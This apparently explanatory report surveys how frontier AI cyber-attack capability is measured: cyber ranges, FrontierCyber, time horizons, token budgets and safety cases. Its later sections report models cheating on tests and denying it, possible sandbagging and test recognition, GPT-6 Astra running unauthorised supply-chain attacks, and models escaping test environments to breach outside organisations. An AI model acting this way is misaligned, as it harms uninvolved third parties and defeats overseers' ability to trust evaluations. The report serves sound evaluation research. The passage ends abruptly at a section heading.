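
The main difficulty is that a model may have seen the answer during training. Advisories, patches and sample exploits for known flaws are often public, so a success can mix reasoning with recall, as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains. Even then, the model may have real work to do in setting up the software, getting its input to the faulty code and adapting the exploit to the target machine.

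In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded most often on a 1-day vulnerability in a small web-server package, which it found and exploited in 66% of attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues rated that task Medium, yet the model succeeded in no more than 50% of attempts on any of the Easy tasks they listed among its successes. The model may have remembered something about the flaw, or the testers may have overestimated the task's difficulty, and the success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

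### Cyber ranges

Irregular's earlier results show why testers went beyond individual tasks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex reports that the model had the necessary technical knowledge but could not reliably order and adapt techniques over a long operation. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, was strong on single tasks but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of that model. Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

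AISI tests the same ability on cyber ranges. Its range called The Last Ones simulates a small corporate network, and the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover the initial break-in. The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. AISI records how many steps the model completes as well as whether it finishes, because a model that reaches step 22 is more dangerous than one that stops at step 3.

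AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial system. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it, but got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

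| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | No complete run; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs; 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | No complete run |
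| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No complete run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 runs that were not interrupted |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

Completion rates on a long attack can rise quickly even when a model improves only a little. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the run, a model that gets through each step 96.3% of the time finishes about 30% of its runs (0.963³²), while one that manages 98.4% finishes about 60%. In real runs a model can often try again after a failure, but the doubling from 3 to 6 completions still doesn't mean that Mythos Preview became twice as skilled. Ten runs per version is also a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, the later version would get at least six of the successes by chance about 18%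 of the time. The completion of Cooling Tower makes chance a less likely explanation.

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access.

### A range with no planted route

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on December 1, 2026, reports results for the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, so to succeed, a model has to find a route that nobody had planned.

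Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test network, which the security company SpecterOps helped build and whose security design the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review. The network's corporate, management and research systems each have their own Windows accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines.

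The model starts on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login details. To succeed, it must recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research systems. The hash is a scrambled form of the password, and on Windows an intruder can often use it in place of the password. The model receives this goal but no hints about how to reach it.

Both Astra models devised experiments, combined what they learned on different machines and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra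 solved the range the first time AISI used it, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

A misconfigured router helped the models. It let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI had not meant them to start so far inside the network. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of Zero Energy will test outside and inside starting positions separately. Until then, the result mostly concerns an intruder who already has a foothold.

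Other features made the network easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so it differed from most companies' networks in ways that might help or hinder an attacker.

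The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points seem right. We can infer little from Zero Energy about a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but it should worry a small hospital with no such team and overdue patches.

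The models also worked without the internet, which a real attacker would have. AISI used to allow access in some tests for that reason. In August 2026, it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access and began to monitor runs live. Safer tests may therefore understate what a model could do with an attacker's usual tools.

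### Attacks on real systems

Even a range without a planted route is a network that somebody built for the test. Irregular's FrontierCyber, introduced in June 2026, instead tests models on current phones, routers, databases and other widely used software. Irregular runs its own copies of these systems, so the model can look for real zero-days without attacking anyone.

Each challenge specifies an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system under attack, with as many of its normal defences as possible. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading a phone's messages or running commands on a server. The configuration sets where the model starts, what tools and information it has, and its time or token limit. Irregular doesn't tell the model which flaw to look for, and usually doesn't know whether one exists.

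One group of challenges puts ordinary image libraries inside services that process files. The model has to make an input that triggers a flaw in the library and uses it to produce a concrete result. Finding a bug in the library is not enough, because the service might never run the faulty code or might block the input before it reaches that code.

As in a CTF, success means obtaining a hidden value that the system reveals only after a real breach. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, a web browser on a phone should not be able to learn which other apps the owner has installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If a model attacking through the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably bypassed this restriction.

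Testers who plant a flaw know roughly how hard it is to find, but Irregular has to predict the difficulty of each challenge. It uses features such as the complexity of the code, how closely other researchers have examined it and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then compares these predictions with the models' results.

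Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large in all three lower bands. But the bands don't rank difficulty very well for these two models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the label of any single challenge that a model solves can't be given much weight.

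The zero scores in the Elite band are also ambiguous. A model that fails a CTF has missed a solution that exists, but in FrontierCyber there may be no usable flaw, or none that anyone could find within the budget. Successes are much easier to interpret. For example, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that let it run its own code with the database server's privileges.

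Astra also exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox that normally isolates web content from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would need another flaw to escape it. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

Results on real systems also go out of date. Once Irregular reports a flaw and the vendor publishes it, the challenge tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and a patch may block that line of attack. Irregular therefore records a snapshot of the software versions, objectives and scoring rules. Even on the same snapshot, it doesn't consider a June run of one model comparable with a September run of another, because new public knowledge may have made the challenges easier. FrontierCyber also includes some older versions with known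 flaws, which Irregular labels separately.

OpenAI evaluated Astra using public and private automated benchmarks together with expert assessments. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench and 38% on FrontierCyber. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cautions that scores from these tests are not interchangeable measures of hacking ability, because the tests use different environments and scoring rules.

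### The time horizon

Testers can put results from many tasks on a single scale by using the time each task takes a human. The research non-profit METR developed this measure, called the time horizon, for software work. Testers measure or estimate how long experts take on each task and record how often the model succeeds at it. They then fit a curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

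The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human task time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which p equals one half. The steepness β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Both h and β come from finding the curve that best fits the model's recorded successes and failures. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, doubling from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same increase in difficulty as doubling from 10 to 20 hours.

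Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Human task time | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) | 73% |
| 60 minutes | 1 / (1 + exp(0)) | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 1 / (1 + exp(1)) | 27% |
| 240 minutes | 1 / (1 + exp(2)) | 12% |

Setting p to 0.8 in the same curve and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of 60 / 2^1.39, or about 23 minutes. If the steepness were 0.5 instead, the 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes, but the 80% horizon would drop to about 9 minutes. It is therefore important to check which success rate a published horizon uses.

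AISI's published figures focus on an 80% success rate. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 minutes or can do everything an expert can do in that time. AISI notes that models easily complete some tasks that people find hard and struggle with others that people do quickly.

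AISI had experts complete just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates of how long the rest would take. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. Estimating a model's time horizon from a fitted curve requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing. Without them, horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours may fit the data almost equally well. AISI could therefore say that both models were far ahead of their predecessors, but not by how much.

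### How fast the horizon has grown

The doubling time is the number of months it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. If the horizon grows from one hour to four hours in ten months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

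Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Australia, made a separate estimate with METR's method, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

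The starting date explains much of the spread in these figures. Lyptus got both of its numbers from the same study, and the longer period gives a slower rate because it includes the years before progress sped up. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months uses a later starting date still, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The most comparable figures are therefore 5.7 and 4.7 months, which are fairly close. In a year, a three-hour horizon would grow to about 13 hours at the first rate and about 18 hours at the second.

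The remaining difference probably has several causes. The two groups used different tasks and different human timings, and each fitted its trend to only a few leading models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. The newest models also raise the trend. 4o4-ai's *import ai 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter about the study, reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were above both of Lyptus's trend lines. The difference in success rates, 50% for Lyptus and 80% for AISI, probably matters less, because AISI's November estimate was eight months at both levels. A larger token budget can lengthen a horizon considerably, but the two groups used similar budgets.

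An earlier study by the founder of Lyptus shows how much the choice of tasks and timings can matter. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) used five existing benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours. He found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. In a later update, *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) listed the use of single attempts among the study's limitations. Going from six minutes to the three hours that Lyptus reported for models of early 2026 would take about five doublings in well under a year. That is much faster than the trend in either study, so most of the jump must come from changes in the method. Horizons from different studies shouldn't be compared as if they were measured the same way.

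AISI finds some reassurance in METR's results for software tasks, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Because METR's results agree with AISI's, the rapid growth is less likely to be specific to AISI's cyber suite. But the confirmation is not fully independent, since software and security skills overlap and both groups test many of the same models.

### Measuring the attacker's costs

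A time horizon does not show which part of an attack has become easier. Google DeepMind's 2025 method starts from this question. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger comes when stages that used to be slow, expensive or too difficult for less skilled attackers become much faster, cheaper or easier.

They divide an attack into seven stages, using a model that defenders already knew as the cyberattack chain:

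1. Reconnaissance: learning about the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing malware or an exploit.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: using a flaw to get in.
5. Installation: establishing a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: communicating with the compromised machines.
7. Actions on objectives: stealing data or doing whatever else the attacker came to do.

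The researchers then put together a "basket" of typical attacks, such as phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, like the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. They based the selection on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had recorded. For each attack, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest to get past. A stage's demands on attackers include time, labour, expertise and the difficulty of repeating it against many targets.

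Suppose a criminal group needs 100 hours to attack a hospital: 10 for reconnaissance, 60 for writing an exploit, 10 for delivery and 20 for avoiding detection while copying data. A model that does all the reconnaissance saves only 10 hours. A model that cuts the exploit work to 6 hours reduces the total to 46, and avoiding detection then takes over 40% of the remaining time. Further progress on exploits would make little difference, and the hospital would do better to spend its money on detecting intruders.

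DeepMind and outside partners wrote 50 new challenges aimed at these bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them at least once and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. It solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information, and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The model often got the details of a command wrong or kept trying slight variations of the same generic attack. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly help with a high-impact one. Models have improved so much since then that this conclusion is now mainly of historical interest.

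The method is more useful than the scores, but it is hard to carry out in full. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to measure, for instance, how much faster a person completes a stage with the model than without it, and then combine such savings into a single score for the model. However, they mostly reported success rates on puzzles. A 40% success rate on evasion tasks doesn't show how many hours a criminal group would save. Measuring that would require testing people working with the model. AISI's Zero Energy test also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

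Rodriguez and colleagues also thought that testers focused too much on exploits and too little on evasion and staying inside a network unnoticed. Irregular's 2026 results suggest this criticism was fair. On Irregular's short, single-skill tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both in attacking simulated networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. If the same pattern holds for attackers, avoiding detection may now be one of their main remaining bottlenecks.

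Ranges without active defenders can't show how large that bottleneck is. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response to future ranges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, also calls for tests against live opponents, now that models have outgrown simpler settings. It acknowledges that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

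## Why a test result is not yet a danger grade

A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can take over that network. To call the model High or Critical on that evidence, a developer must also assume that the simulation resembles real targets and that the model succeeded without cheating. A developer that decides a model is below a tier because it failed a test assumes that the model had enough time, had the right tools, and was trying.

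### The safety case template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out these assumptions as a chain of claims. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. The template uses an inability argument, in which the model is considered safe to release because it couldn't help much with a serious attack even without safeguards.

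The developer starts with the easiest ways the model could cause serious harm. In one example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next grade of attacker. If the model can't provide that much help, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder scenarios.

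The developer can't feasibly test the scenario directly, so it substitutes two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The pass marks depend on how well people at each level do without the model. The argument then rests on several claims, and Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or reasons each claim might be false.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could defeat it |
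|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack will not cause unacceptable harm | Monitoring after release; a plan for taking the model offline | Harm may outpace the response; the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model |
| The developer chose the right attack scenarios | Threat research; outside experts | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| The puzzles and pass marks reflect real attacks | Trials with people at each skill level; expert estimates | The developer may favour puzzles the model does badly on; separate scores may miss what skills can do in combination |
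| The model scored below the pass marks | Test results; independent review | Mistakes in running the tests or interpreting the results |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of the testing; extra training on similar tasks | Attackers may have better techniques or private data; the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging |

The conclusion follows only if all five claims are true. The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59% (0.9⁵).

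Current evidence is weakest on whether the tasks reflect real attacks and whether testers bring out a model's full ability. For the strongest models, though, the argument already fails at the pass marks. RAND had given people up to eight hours to work on a set of puzzles with help from August 2025 chatbots, and found no statistically significant uplift. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same puzzles to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code, a program that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer. Claude Code solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that required no knowledge of security.

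Both the models and the way people used them changed between the two studies, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. But a developer who relied on the chatbot study would have badly underestimated what a novice could do a few months later.

A developer can still argue that a model lacks the capabilities of the next tier up, for example that a High model is not Critical. Otherwise, it needs to argue either that safeguards will stop the model from doing harm or that the model will behave well even though it could do harm. Goemans and colleagues mention both arguments.

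### Scores rise with the computing budget

Testers limit how many tokens a model may use so that tests stay affordable. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference, because models soon got stuck and extra tokens mostly added cost. In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true. AISI and Irregular had each tested older and newer models with far larger budgets than usual, and AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The newer models kept improving as the budget grew, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

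AISI found that the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As a formula:

s(B) = s(B₀) + k × log₂(B / B₀)

Here s(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, B₀ is the starting budget and k is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so k is about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, reaching a 50% success rate would take another 3.7 doublings, for a total budget of about 650 million tokens. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

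Such budgets are expensive for testers, who must run many tasks repeatedly, but much less so for attackers. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At the same prices, a 650-million-token run would cost less than $800, far less than the ransom a criminal group might demand from a hospital.

A low token limit hides a model's ability on the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, while an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work would take billions. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour corporate range, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

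Time horizons depend heavily on the token budget. At the frontier, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Lyptus found a similar effect at the 50% level. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. At the doubling time of 5.7 months that Lyptus measured, new models would take about ten months to make the same gain.

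Part of the increase may come from how the tasks were re-run. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. If each re-run was a fresh attempt, the model got a second chance at those tasks but kept all its earlier successes. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 75% of the time with two tries, even if the budget stayed the same. Much of the gain was likely real, given AISI's results, but a single ten-million-token attempt at each task would probably not have produced the 10.5-hour figure.

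The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of four months at the lower budget would be two and a half months at the higher one.

### What budget a common standard should fix

Testers currently set very different token limits, from about two million for measuring time horizons to 100 million for AISI's ranges. Anthropic allowed three million per trial when it tested whether models could turn Firefox patches into working demonstrations of the flaws they fixed. A common scale that ignored these differences could put the same model in different tiers depending on who tested it.

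AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token limit when measuring time horizons so that models stay comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. The low limit is useful for tracking a trend, but not for deciding whether a model is dangerous, since attackers don't have to observe it.

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is closer to an attacker's concerns. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose each run costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time with a small budget, $20 and 20% with a medium one, and $80 and 40% with a large one. The costs per success are then $250, $100 and $200. AISI recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, which here is the medium one.

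An attacker with unlimited attempts would also choose the medium budget, because $80 buys four attempts and, if they are independent, a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one succeeds. But an intruder in a monitored hospital network may get only one attempt, and the large budget then doubles his chance of success. A standard that tested only at the cheapest point would not measure that higher chance.

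AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more computing power still lets a model complete harder tasks. This is the better basis for a tier because it is meant to find the limit of the model's ability. It may not always be practical, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges.

A common standard would probably need two budgets. The first, a low, fixed number of tokens, would keep results comparable from year to year. The second, used to assign the tier, should be the amount of money the assumed attacker could plausibly spend, because tokens get cheaper and a fixed number would gradually become affordable to everyone. If the success rate is still rising at that spending limit, the developer should treat the result as a lower bound, as OpenAI's Governance Framework already does.

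Tokens are also only one part of elicitation. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin had used additional training and human expertise, which a token limit doesn't capture.

### How far a simulation resembles a real target

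Most ranges have no active defenders, and adding them could sharply lower a model's completion rate. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack in 60% of its runs on an undefended range. If each step carried a 1% chance of alerting a defender who then shut the intruder out, the completion rate would fall to about 43% (0.6 × 0.99³²). At 5% per step, it would fall to about 12%. Tests without defenders don't show which figure is closer to the truth, and the difference could change the model's danger tier.

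Other gaps make the tests harder than a real attack. In Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, no human steered the models, and the network had none of the forgotten old systems that real organisations accumulate. Engadget quotes AISI as believing that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it has reported. But Mathur reports AISI's view that real attackers would also have to deal with the model's safeguards, gain initial access to the network, and avoid or outpace any security team.

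Someone therefore has to combine the result with knowledge of real networks. The NCSC's Peter Haigh did this when he judged it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK companies' networks on their own, as Help Net Security reports. He relied on the security practices his agency commonly sees, and AISI's test contains no information about those. His judgement seems reasonable, but it doesn't specify the share, which could be 2% or 40% of companies, and a danger grade might well depend on that figure.

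*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An evaluation should therefore specify the attacker, what the attacker already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and what work humans still have to do, and should consider whether defenders gain from the same skill. Zero Energy defined a clear harmful outcome but did not specify an attacker, so it measures ability much better than uplift.

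### When every model passes

A test can separate two models only if at least one of them sometimes fails. Slater said his company had concluded by late 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated", meaning the best systems solved nearly everything in them. Axios also quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that tests meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months".

A saturated test can still establish that a model has reached a tier if the tasks match the threshold, because a perfect score rules out the claim that the model can't do them. But it can't measure how far past the threshold the model is. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can't measure whether a later model is any better at writing exploits.

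Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy in one model generation. It clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but its success rates can't separate the Astras from each other. Even a perfect record leaves the true success rate uncertain, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would complete all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

When success rates no longer distinguish models, time and cost still can. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy much faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra. Cheaper attacks increase the danger from a criminal group that wants to attack many hospitals, but tiers based only on whether a model can do something don't reflect that increase.

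Harder tests are only a temporary solution, as Zero Energy showed. Adding defenders would help, but two testers could then give the same model different grades because one had hired a better security team.

### Cheating and recognising a test

A score is also misleading if the model got it in the wrong way. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that is outside the task or against its rules. In July 2026 AISI reported on five models, using an automated monitor to look for cheating in their test runs. All five had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

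| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They didn't clearly rise or fall with ability, and AISI thinks how developers train a model matters more.

These were attempts to cheat, and cheating distorts a score mostly when it succeeds and goes unnoticed. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published results and know of no such case. But AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

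Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because models did not reliably admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. The cheating was often missing from their written reasoning too. A model can also get credit it didn't earn without breaking any rule. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target. If testers don't reset the target, they may credit the second model with the first one's work.

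Scores can also be too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of 6,390 transcripts, found runs in which the model refused the task or its tools malfunctioned. A pass rate counts these runs as failures, although they aren't evidence that the model was unable to do the task.

Sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test, would be harder to detect. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They suggested checking for it by training the model on similar tasks, which should make it hard for a sandbagging model to keep its score down.

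A model would have to recognise a test before it could sandbag, and there is now evidence that models can. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns readers in its change log to take the model's awareness of evaluations into account. These findings do not show that a model has deliberately failed a cyber test, but they do make a low score from a highly capable model weaker evidence of safety than the same score was in 2024.

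### Ability and tendency

Most cyber tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. A model may also attack a target nobody told it to attack, and these tests don't measure how often that happens.

In September 2026, AISI used simulations that touched no live systems to count how often models completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of their task. Such an attack targets software that others depend on, like the image library behind the hospital's system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block this behaviour.

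Unclear instructions explain only part of this. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

The rates mix tendency with ability, since a model has to attempt an attack and also succeed. A model that tried in 40% of runs and succeeded in 73% of those attempts would score 29.2%, the same as a more skilled model that tried in 30% and almost always succeeded. GPT-5.5's zero may partly reflect a lack of skill. AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently because of it. It still thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

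OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. Socket quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise describes Astra as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results could be correct, because a model may respect limits in one kind of task and ignore them in another. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, as AISI's result illustrates.

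How much tendency should affect a grade depends on the danger. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised action itself. Tendency matters little in the first case, since a criminal will tell the model to attack, but a great deal in the second. A single tier covering both would hide the difference between a skilled model that keeps to its instructions and an equally skilled one that doesn't, so a common standard should probably report tendency separately. A measurement of tendency is also likely to go out of date sooner than one of ability, because a developer can change a model's tendencies through further training without making it less able.

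### When a test causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during an internal cyber evaluation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. According to CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

Other testers have had similar failures. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its evaluations. After its own incident in August, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that AISI had told the agents which systems they could attack but had not explicitly told them how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause.

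These incidents limit how far testers can close the gaps in realism and elicitation. Internet access, larger budgets and disabled safeguards bring a test closer to what a determined attacker could do, but they also increase the harm if the model leaves the test environment. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions and that, after these failures, testers should not try to make them do so. A common standard would therefore have to specify containment as well as budget.

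## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government had to judge within hours how dangerous one jailbreak was. They had no common scale and reached opposite conclusions. Anthropic then took its two strongest models offline worldwide.

### The release and the Amazon report

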